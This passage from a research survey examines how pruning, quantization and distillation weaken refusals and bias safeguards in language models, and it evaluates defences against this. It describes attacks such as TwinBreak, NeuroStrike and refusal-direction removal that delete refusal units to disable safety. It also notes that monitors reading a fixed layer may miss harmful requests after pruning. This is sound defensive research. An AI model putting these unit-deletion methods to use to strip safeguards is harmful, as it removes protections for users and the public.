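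Lin and colleagues report that distillation raised all four of Qwen2.5-3B's scores by between 0.9 and 2.5 points. They trained it on ordinary instructions using the outputs of a teacher, Qwen2.5-7B. But the student was already a finished chat model, and they report no version trained on the same instructions without the teacher, so the extra training alone could have caused the gains.

Distilling on harmless tasks can weaken refusals in student models that already had safety training, according to *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026). The effect was greater when the training examples used the chat format, which also made the student worse at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones internally. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports the same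 effect from distillation meant to make students safer.

### Does general quality predict safety?

Von Rad and colleagues tested 17 compressed models. Those that kept more general ability also tended to keep more truthfulness, robustness and ethics, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.90, but the correlation with safety was −0.04. With so few models, the true safety correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.45, and noise in the safety score would push the measured value towards zero. The result does not support using general ability as a substitute for safety tests, but it does not establish that the two are unrelated.

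Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, looked for individual failures among 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. The versions include AWQ and GPTQ at 4 bits and several levels of GGUF, a family of formats popular for running models locally. Kadadekar called a version a "hidden danger" if its text quality stayed within two points of the original's, or improved, while its refusals of harmful requests fell by at least ten points.

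| Format | Versions tested | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GGUF, 8-bit (Q8_0) | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| GGUF, 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, 3-bit (Q3_K_S) | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| GGUF, 2-bit (Q2_K) | 6 | 1 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

The last column is based on a language model's judgements. On the study's direct measure, the losses were sometimes larger, reaching 68 points for Llama-3.2-1B with GPTQ. These losses exceed most of those reported earlier for pruning, including those from removing whole blocks. The 4-bit GGUF versions barely changed, so knowing only that a model is 4-bit does little to predict whether it will still refuse.

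The main quality measure was similarity to reference text, which is a weak test of ability. This score rose by eight points in the two Llama-3.2-1B versions that lost most of their refusals, but a harder test might have detected some of the damage.

Kadadekar also compared every quality measure with every safety measure, 36 pairs in all, and found that each correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If quality and safety were unrelated, and each of six models were equally likely to give a positive or a negative correlation, the signs would be mixed with probability

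1 − 2 · (1/2)⁶ ≈ 97%

The result fits the absence of a relationship, but does not show that quality and safety move in opposite directions in some models.

The refusal direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original model's in every quantized version tested, including those that refused far less. In the pruned models that Chhabra and Khalili studied, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.90. A model can evidently keep its refusal direction almost intact and still refuse less often, so this similarity is a poor way to compare pruning and quantization.

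Results also differ on which quantization method is safest. Hong and colleagues found AWQ more stable than GPTQ, Lin and colleagues found the reverse, and both methods often failed in Kadadekar's tests.

### Answers that change while the average stays the same

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared individual answers before and after quantization. They tested ten models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, each in five quantized versions, on 13 bias datasets. Even where the average bias score did not change significantly, up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased.

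Suppose a model gives 300 biased answers to 1,000 questions. If quantization makes 105 of those answers unbiased and 105 others biased, 21% of all the answers have changed, but the number of biased answers is still 300. The new biased answers may be biased against different groups. Within a single model, bias against one group could rise by as much as 18.6% while bias against another fell by 14.1%.

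Quantization changed uncertain answers most often, as one would expect from a small disturbance. Depending on the dataset, 10 to 20% of highly uncertain answers flipped, compared with fewer than 2% of confident ones on most datasets. When Hua and colleagues trained models to be less certain before quantizing them, more answers flipped, which suggests that uncertainty is a cause. Quantizing to 4 bits changed four to six times as many answers as quantizing to 8 bits. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

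The 21% figure comes from open-ended conversations that another model, Llama Guard 3, classified as harmful or harmless, so some flips may be classification errors. On BBQ, 13 to 14% of answers flipped. The researchers chose the answer whose words had the highest average probability, and "unknown" received almost no probability. The models' typical uncertainty on BBQ was 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the value for an even split between two of three options (log 2 / log 3). Many of these flips were probably nearly random choices between the two people in the question, made by models that might have answered "unknown" if asked in another way.

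Rath and Maliakkal compare the 21% from Hua and colleagues with their own figure of 47 to 59% for newly biased questions, and conclude that pruning poses a categorically greater risk than quantization. But their figure comes from models badly damaged by pruning to 70% sparsity, and it counts a question as newly biased if any of five answers is stereotyped, whereas Hua and colleagues compared one answer with another. At 50% sparsity with Wanda, the figure was 1.3% for Gemma, 7.9% for Phi and 41% for Mistral. A fair comparison would require quantizing and pruning the same models, asking them the same questions once, and counting changes in both directions.

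### Effects that come from the measurement

Some reported effects of quantization are artifacts of the tests used to measure them. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) compares 16-bit versions of eight models, which have 135 million to 1.7 billion weights, with versions in two common quantized formats, the 8-bit LLM.int8() and the 4-bit NF4.

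If a model's true refusal rate is π, an automatic detector reports

m = r · π + (1 − c) · (1 − π)

where r is the share of refusals it catches and c is the share of other responses it correctly leaves unmarked. A detector that is equally inaccurate before and after compression can shrink a real change but cannot create one. The danger is that its accuracy changes too. Suppose a model refuses 60% of requests both before and after quantization, but afterwards words its refusals differently, so that the detector catches 80% of them instead of 90%. With no false alarms, the reported rate falls from 54% to 48%, though the model refuses exactly as often.

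Abbas and colleagues found that part of the loss of refusals was real. Using a corrected phrase-matching program, they found that refusals fell by an average of 4.7 percentage points across the eight models at 4 bits. After they used human labels to correct for the program's errors, the fall was 3.6 points, and harmful answers rose by 2.6 points. This correction relies on only 100 labelled responses, on which the two annotators often disagreed at first. It also assumes that responses the automatic tools classify alike are equally likely to be harmful at both precisions. If that likelihood were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits, the estimated rise in harmful answers would disappear.

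The question format mattered more. In HaluEval, a model chooses between a correct answer and a hallucinated one. The table shows how 4-bit storage changed SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy on the same questions under four scoring rules.

| How the researchers scored the answer | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Average probability of the answer's words | +9.8 points |
| Total probability of the answer's words | +0.8 points |
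| Choice of letter, original order | −13.6 points |
| Choice of letter, averaged over both orders | −7.3 points |

Many small models choose multiple-choice answers by position. SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% when the correct answer always came first and 0.5% when it came last. Quantization changed these position preferences in all eight models. In the released version of TruthfulQA, the correct answer comes first. Scoring by letter on this benchmark produced 10 significant changes in 32 tests, while scoring by the answer's words produced none in 48.

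The largest apparent loss of confidence calibration had a similar cause. On a set of yes/no questions, quantizing SmolLM2-135M to 4 bits raised its expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.154. The model barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones at either precision, but its share of "yes" answers fell from 58% to 19%. With that shift removed, the ECE was 0.031 lower than before quantization.

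Models in the 8-bit format also gave different answers depending on which other questions were in the same batch. Rearranging the batches changed 0.8 to 6.4% of answers, which in some models was more than quantization itself had changed. This happened because the 8-bit format rounds the model's internal values as well as its weights. The 4-bit format, which rounds only the weights, did not have this problem.

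### Whether pruning studies have the same faults

Abbas and colleagues tested no pruned models, but several of these faults could easily affect pruning studies. Dhoka's group, Chhabra and Khalili, and Wei's group all detected refusals by matching phrases. Heavy pruning can change a model's wording more than 4-bit rounding does, so the detector's accuracy may also change more, and it could either overcount or undercount refusals.

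Letter preferences are a particular concern for Rath and Maliakkal's bias results because the models were asked to answer with a letter. If the order of the options varies between questions, a pruned model that always chose "A" would give stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and "unknown" answers about a third of the time each. Gemma pruned to 70% sparsity gave almost exactly this split. Asking each question with the options in every order would show whether it was choosing by position. Changes in calibration after pruning need a similar check, since a pruned model may also have shifted towards one label.

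The batch problem should be rare in pruning studies, because most pruned models still compute in 16 bits, where rearranging batches changed at most 0.6% of answers. Probe pruning is an exception because it chooses which channels to remove for each batch, so whether the pruned model accepts a harmful request could depend on the other prompts in that batch. Patel and colleagues' false acceptance rates might therefore change if someone reran the test with the same prompts in a different order.

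## Keeping or restoring safety in a pruned model

Developers can protect a pruned model's safety by considering it when they choose what to delete, putting weights back afterwards, training the pruned model, or preparing the original model before pruning. The option that takes the least work is to use refusals as the calibration data, which lowered attack success in Chhabra and Khalili's tests. That method makes the same deletions for every request, while Patel and colleagues let the deletions depend on the request.

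### Protecting channels while the model runs

Their method, Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning, adds a check for harmful prompts to probe pruning, which chooses the channels to skip again for each batch.

In preparation, the researchers run three kinds of text through the model: web pages, harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, and harmful jailbreak prompts. For each kind they record every channel's energy, the sum of its squared values. The model then handles each new batch in three steps:

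1. It runs a few selected tokens a few layers ahead and measures the energy of each channel.
2. It compares this pattern with the harmless and harmful records.
3. If the pattern is closer to the harmful record, it keeps the channels that were most active on harmful prompts and fills the remaining places by the ordinary importance score. Otherwise it uses only the ordinary score.

The comparison first rescales each pattern so that its values add up to 1. It then measures the distance from the new pattern p to each record with the same formula that distillation uses to compare a student with its teacher. Suppose there are two channels, with p = (0.7, 0.3), a harmful record of (0.8, 0.2) and a harmless record of (0.4, 0.6). The distances are 0.03 and 0.18, so the pattern is closer to the harmful record and the protection should switch on. (The inequality printed in the paper would switch it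 on in the opposite case. The paper's diagram describes the sensible direction, so this is probably a misprint.)

If a matrix has 1,000 channels and the model skips 30% of them, the check can reserve 300 of the remaining 700. Patel and colleagues call the reserved channels alignment-critical circuits, but they selected them only for being active on harmful prompts, and many may be just as active on harmless ones. Reserving the 300 channels most active on ordinary text instead would show whether it matters that the channels were selected using harmful prompts.

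At 30% pruning, Llama-2-7B Chat refused 57% of test prompts with the new method, 38% with ordinary probe pruning and 32% with random pruning. The paper's headline improvement of 50% is the relative gain over ordinary probe pruning, a rise of 19 percentage points. For Gemma-3-12B, the relative gain was 13%. The new method and ordinary probe pruning keep the same number of channels, so they need about the same computation, although the researchers estimated this from the model's dimensions and did not time it.

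The next table shows how often the pruned models accepted requests that the original had refused.

| | Probe pruning | With the harm check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B Chat, 15% pruned | 29.0% | 20.1% |
| Llama-2-7B Chat, 30% pruned | 31.3% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 15% pruned | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 30% pruned | 16.9% | 9.2% |

The check helped in every case, but pruned Llama-2 still accepted a fifth to a quarter of the requests that the original model had refused. The pruned models did not simply refuse more of everything, since unnecessary refusals would have lowered Llama-2's overall agreement with the original's decisions, which instead rose from 62% to 74% at 30% pruning. Patel and colleagues do not report a separate refusal rate for harmless prompts, and they did not test an attacker who knows about the check and writes harmful prompts that resemble the harmless record.

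### Putting deleted weights back

Li and colleagues restore safety after pruning, without changing the pruning method. Their Hierarchical Safety Realignment restores a few deleted weights in models that take images as well as text. It needs a copy of the original model and two sets of examples, one of harmful requests with refusals and one of ordinary requests with answers.

The first step is to find the attention heads that matter most for safety. The researchers nearly switch off each head in turn by multiplying one of its matrices by a very small number, then measure how far the model's internal states on harmful requests rotate from their original directions. They keep the heads that cause the largest change. They kept four of the 1,024 heads in LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral.

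The second step ranks the weights within those heads twice, by importance for refusals and by importance for ordinary answers. The weights to restore are

S = (S_safety(q) ∩ S_ordinary(p_max)) − S_ordinary(p)

Here S(q) is the top fraction q of a ranking, and p is the fraction of weights pruning kept. For LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral at 50% sparsity, p was 50%, q was 35% and p_max was 70%. The rule treats four example weights as follows:

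| | Position in ordinary ranking | Position in safety ranking | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Top 40% | Top 80% | Never deleted |
| B | Top 60% | Top 20% | Restored |
| C | Top 60% | Top 60% | Stays deleted |
| D | Top 90% | Top 5% | Stays deleted |

Weight D is very important for refusals and almost useless for anything else, so it is the kind of weight one would most want to restore. The limit p_max excludes it to protect general ability. In the one model where Li and colleagues removed the limit, general ability did not suffer and unsafe responses fell slightly, from 16.0% to 15.3%.

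The main results are for models pruned to 50% sparsity with Wanda. Utility is the average score on two tests of image and document understanding.

| | Unsafe: original | Pruned | Restored | Utility: pruned | Restored | Weights restored per million deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.9% | 14.5% | 11.0% | 88.6 | 88.6 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.8% | 22.2% | 16.8% | 76.1 | 77.3 | 2 |
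| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 14.7% | 17.6% | 14.6% | 65.2 | 64.9 | 39 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 15.3% | 18.1% | 17.1% | 65.0 | 64.7 | 180 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 | 12.9% | 17.7% | 17.0% | 70.7 | 70.5 | 80 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 2.7% | 9.0% | 7.9% | 67.4 | 65.5 | 7 |

Restoring so few weights barely reduces sparsity, but it usually recovers only part of the lost safety. Qwen2.5-VL recovered 27% of its lost safety and still gave unsafe responses almost six times as often as the original model. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral recovered completely, but it had lost only three points. That result also comes from the best of several settings tried on the same test questions, so the true recovery is probably smaller.

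The smaller improvements may be due to chance. Each average covers 968 requests and has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is as large as the gains for the last three models in the table. But all six models improved, so the method probably has some effect.

It is less clear that the restored weights are specific to safety. In Qwen2-VL pruned to 60% sparsity, the repair lowered unsafe responses from 27.1% to 25.6% but raised utility from 48 to 63, so at that sparsity it mainly restored general ability. Restoring the same number of weights, chosen by the ordinary ranking alone, would be a useful comparison.

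Li and colleagues also tried restoring every deleted weight in the chosen heads. In Qwen2.5-VL, this restored 650 times as many weights as the selective repair, but 9.4% of responses on one test were unsafe, compared with 9.0% after the selective repair. They conclude that some weights harm safety, but the difference is two responses out of 500, which is too small to support that conclusion.

The repair also helped after 2:4 pruning, lowering unsafe responses in Qwen2.5-VL from 13.9% to 11.4%. But every weight it restores leaves three non-zero weights in a group of four, which breaks the pattern that makes such models fast. The main tests did not include harmless requests that look dangerous, or attacks designed for the repaired model.

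### Healing with different data

Most developers who remove whole blocks from a model train it briefly afterwards, a step called healing. Dhoka and colleagues found that, depending on the training data, healing can return the model's refusal rate to its original level, raise it above that level, or leave it much lower.

The training data came from the same six pools as the calibration examples: structured output, tool use, instruction following, mathematics, safety and general instructions. The unpruned model wrote all the answers, so the pruned model learned to imitate it, including any tendency to refuse too often.

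The researchers compared three ways of dividing one million training tokens among the pools. The first gave every pool an equal share, and the second gave more to abilities that pruning had damaged more. The third used a planner that predicted, from 21 short trial runs, which mixture would restore the most ability overall. They also healed with equal shares for 4.48 million tokens, which matched the planner's total including its trial runs.

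The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The unsafe refusal rates marked "about" follow from the published balanced scores and safe refusal rates.

| | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpruned | 97% | 51% | 46 points |
| Equal shares, 1 million tokens | about 99% | 59% | 40 points |
| Equal shares, 4.48 million tokens | about 98% | 52% | 46 points |
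| Shares by damage, 1 million tokens | about 68% | 9% | 59 points |
| Planner, 1 million tokens | 50% | 6% | 44 points |

The planner gave Qwen no safety data. The other pools consist mostly of examples of the model doing what the user asks, so healing on them probably taught it to comply. When every pool had an equal share, Qwen learned to refuse again but also over-refused like the original model, and training for longer barely helped.

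The model best distinguished safe from unsafe prompts when the training data was divided according to how much pruning had damaged each ability. The test scores suggest that the safety pool received only about 5% of the tokens under this method, because refusal had suffered less than most abilities. A small amount of safety data may therefore be better than a large amount when the original model refuses too much. This evidence comes from one model tested on 100 prompts of each kind, and that model still refused far fewer unsafe prompts than it did before pruning.

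SmolLM2-1.7B showed a similar trade-off. It refused 75% of unsafe prompts and 21% of safe ones with equal shares, compared with 43% and 8% when using a version of the planner that gave no credit for exceeding the original model's scores.

Healing models this small takes little compute. Training on one million tokens took 239 to 371 updates, and many runs fitted on a laptop's graphics processor. Dhoka and colleagues recommend reporting the two refusal rates separately. Their unsafe prompts were all plain requests, so it is unknown whether a healed model that refuses them would also resist jailbreaks.

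### Pruning before or after fine-tuning

Healing means training a chat model again after pruning. Developers who have the base model and the fine-tuning data could instead prune first and fine-tune once. Xu and colleagues compared the two orders on Llama-2-7B, using the same instruction data and 50% sparsity.

| | MT-Bench: pruned last | Pruned first | MMLU: pruned last | Pruned first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
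| Magnitude | 2.68 | 5.09 | 31.1% | 38.6% |
| SparseGPT | 4.12 | 5.18 | 39.6% | 41.5% |
| Wanda | 3.86 | 5.25 | 36.7% | 39.6% |
| GBLM | 3.56 | 5.03 | 34.5% | 39.6% |

Pruning before fine-tuning gave better results on both tests with every method, and also in the 4:8 pattern. The unpruned model scored 5.93 and 48.8%. Fine-tuning after pruning lets the remaining weights compensate for the removed ones, so the choice of pruning method also matters less.

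The models pruned before fine-tuning wrote slightly less toxic text overall than those pruned after it, but toxicity was below 1% in both cases. Each order produced the more truthful model in four of eight comparisons. On the bias benchmarks BBQ and UnQover, the models pruned first were more biased overall. Xu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning itself increases the kind of bias these benchmarks measure while making free text less toxic.

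The models pruned last may also look less biased because they guess more. They were less accurate on BBQ questions that have a definite answer. Comparing only questions both models understand would help separate these explanations.

This experiment did not measure refusals. Pruning before safety training seems sensible because the training would then shape the weights that people will use. But most people who compress models download finished chat models and do not have the developer's safety data.

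### Spreading refusal over more weights

Some researchers try to change the original model so that deleting a few weights cannot disable refusal. They are mainly concerned about an attacker who downloads an open model and deliberately prunes it. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) temporarily deletes the weights that refusal depends on and trains the model to refuse without them.

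They delete whole units instead of scattered single weights. A unit is the set of weights that produces one of the internal values of a feed-forward layer. They find the relevant units with TwinBreak, an attack they helped develop. It runs pairs of nearly identical prompts, one harmful and one harmless, and deletes the 1% of units whose values differ most. It does this five times, searching again after each deletion.

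The training then has four steps:

1. Freeze all the selected units and delete the most important fifth of them.
2. Train the rest of the model, except its first and last blocks, to prefer safe responses to harmful ones.
3. Delete another fifth every 200 steps, until all the selected units are gone.
4. When training ends, put all the deleted units back.

The training uses direct preference optimisation, which compares the model with a frozen reference copy. For a preferred response c and a rejected response r, the loss is

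L = −log σ(β · [log(π(c)/π_ref(c)) − log(π(r)/π_ref(r))])

where π and π_ref are the probabilities under the two models, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β sets how strongly preferences count. If the two models agree, the loss is 0.69. If training raises the logarithm of the refusal's probability by 5 and lowers that of the harmful answer by 5, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.31. While the selected units are missing, only the other weights can produce this improvement.

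Dashtbani and Dmitrienko trained the models on 1,000 preference pairs about safety, 850 ordinary instructions and 150 safe prompts from XSTest, then ran the attacks again. NeuroStrike is another attack that deletes units. "Direction removed" means erasing the refusal direction from the model's internal states. The first three columns show average harmfulness on the StrongREJECT scale from 0 to 1. The fourth shows the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled, averaged over ten ways of rewording them.

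| | TwinBreak | NeuroStrike | Direction removed | Reworded requests | Over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 42% → 13% | 2% → 4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48% → 18% | 5% → 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53% → 33% | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 69% → 27% | 3% → 1% |

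Every attack became less effective on every model, including attacks not used in training. The gains were smallest for Llama-3.2-3B. MMLU accuracy changed by −3.2 to +0.7 points, and the largest loss on any of five benchmarks was 3.7 points, on a science exam. The over-refusal figures are probably too favourable, because the 100 test prompts came from the same collection as 150 of the training prompts.

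On Gemma-2-2B, ordinary preference training on the same data lowered the TwinBreak score from 0.71 to 0.52, and deleting random units during training lowered it to 0.50. Deleting the selected units all at once gave 0.38, and deleting them gradually gave 0.23. So some of the benefit came from the extra safety training, but most depended on removing the right units. Training for twice as long raised the score to 0.32, which suggests that the method is sensitive to its settings.

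The researchers also let the attacker delete more units by extending TwinBreak from five rounds to fifteen. This raised the attack's score to 0.27 for Gemma, 0.25 for Llama-3-8B, 0.39 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.29 for Qwen, still far below the scores for the unprotected models. They did not consider attackers who fine-tune the model. Anyone who can delete units from an open model can also fine-tune it, and in earlier experiments, fine-tuning on 100 or fewer harmful examples disabled refusal.

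*Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea but interferes less with training. The method needs about 600 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one harmless request. It switches off the selected units only while the model is learning to refuse the harmful requests, for the first 50 tokens of each response. All the weights remain trainable. On the harmless requests, the complete model learns to match the original model's probabilities, which discourages it from refusing everything. Most runs took less than an hour on one processor.

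After this training, the researchers searched each model again for units to delete, with a different selection rule from the one used in training. Across ten models, the number of harmful responses to 313 requests fell from a range of 80–279 to a range of 1–44. The published figures for SafeNeuron, an older defence that freezes the selected units while training the rest, range from 20 to 270. Training the model to work without those units therefore seems to spread refusal better than freezing them, though SafeNeuron did slightly better on Gemma-7B (23 against 30).

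Gemma-7B also lost the most accuracy on grade-school mathematics, falling from 33% to 26%. Most other models lost little, and some improved. Ying and colleagues checked for unwanted refusals by counting refusal phrases in answers to 100 mathematics problems, but such problems hardly resemble the harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

An attack on Llama-3.2-1B deleted more and more units in order of importance, but the model never gave harmful responses to more than 6% of requests. After 10% of the units were deleted, a judge model rated every response invalid. The attack destroyed the model's ability to write before it could restore harmful answers.

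### Tests that are still missing

The remedies have been through quite different tests.

| Remedy | Model pruned for compression? | Attack recomputed for the protected model? | Over-refusal measured? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm check during pruning | Yes | No | Only as part of overall agreement |
| Restoring deleted weights | Yes | No | No |
| Healing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pruning before fine-tuning | Yes | No | No |
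| Addition by Subtraction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mask2Shield | No | Yes | Only on mathematics problems |

Nobody has yet tested any of these remedies on a model pruned for compression against an attack recomputed for that model. Addition by Subtraction and Mask2Shield might help with ordinary pruning, since refusal that depends on more weights should survive more deletions. But the new refusal weights could matter little for ordinary text, and then Wanda would delete them as readily as the old ones. Pruning two copies of a model to 50% sparsity, one trained with either method and one without, and comparing their refusals would show whether the training helps.

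A defence that stops one attack also may not stop another. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested Circuit Breaker, an older defence that trains a model to divert harmful internal states. On Llama-3-8B, it held TwinBreak to a score of 0.16, but NeuroStrike reached 0.79. Both attacks delete units and differ mainly in how they choose them.

### Why a pruned model needs its own tests

A safety test on the original model records whether it refused each request, but not how close it came to complying. Suppose a model begins a refusal with 99% probability for one request and 55% for another. If it always picks the likelier option, the test records two refusals. Now suppose pruning lowers the score for refusing by 1 relative to the score for answering. The probabilities become

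1 / (1 + e^(−3.6)) ≈ 97% and 1 / (1 + e^(0.8)) ≈ 31%

so the pruned model refuses the first request and answers the second. The original's perfect result gave no warning of this. The 13-billion-weight Llama-2 Chat was a real case, since it had resisted every adversarial suffix until Wei and colleagues deleted a small share of its weights.

Huang and colleagues warn that safety can weaken while scores on benchmarks of general ability hardly change, so those benchmarks cannot show whether a pruned model is still safe. Xu and colleagues recommend always reporting safety alongside perplexity, with separate results for each social group and dialect.

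Safety tools fitted to the original model may also need adjusting after pruning. In four of the five pruned models that Chhabra and Khalili examined, the most effective refusal direction came from a different layer or token position than in the original model, while in all four quantized models it stayed at the same layer and position. A monitor that reads this direction at a fixed layer and position could therefore work on the original model and a quantized copy but miss harmful requests in a pruned one.

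Later changes to a pruned model can also make earlier safety results out of date. Healing changed the share of safe prompts that Qwen2.5-1.5B refused to anywhere between 6% and 59%, so a test run after pruning but before healing would not have measured the behavior of the model that users received.
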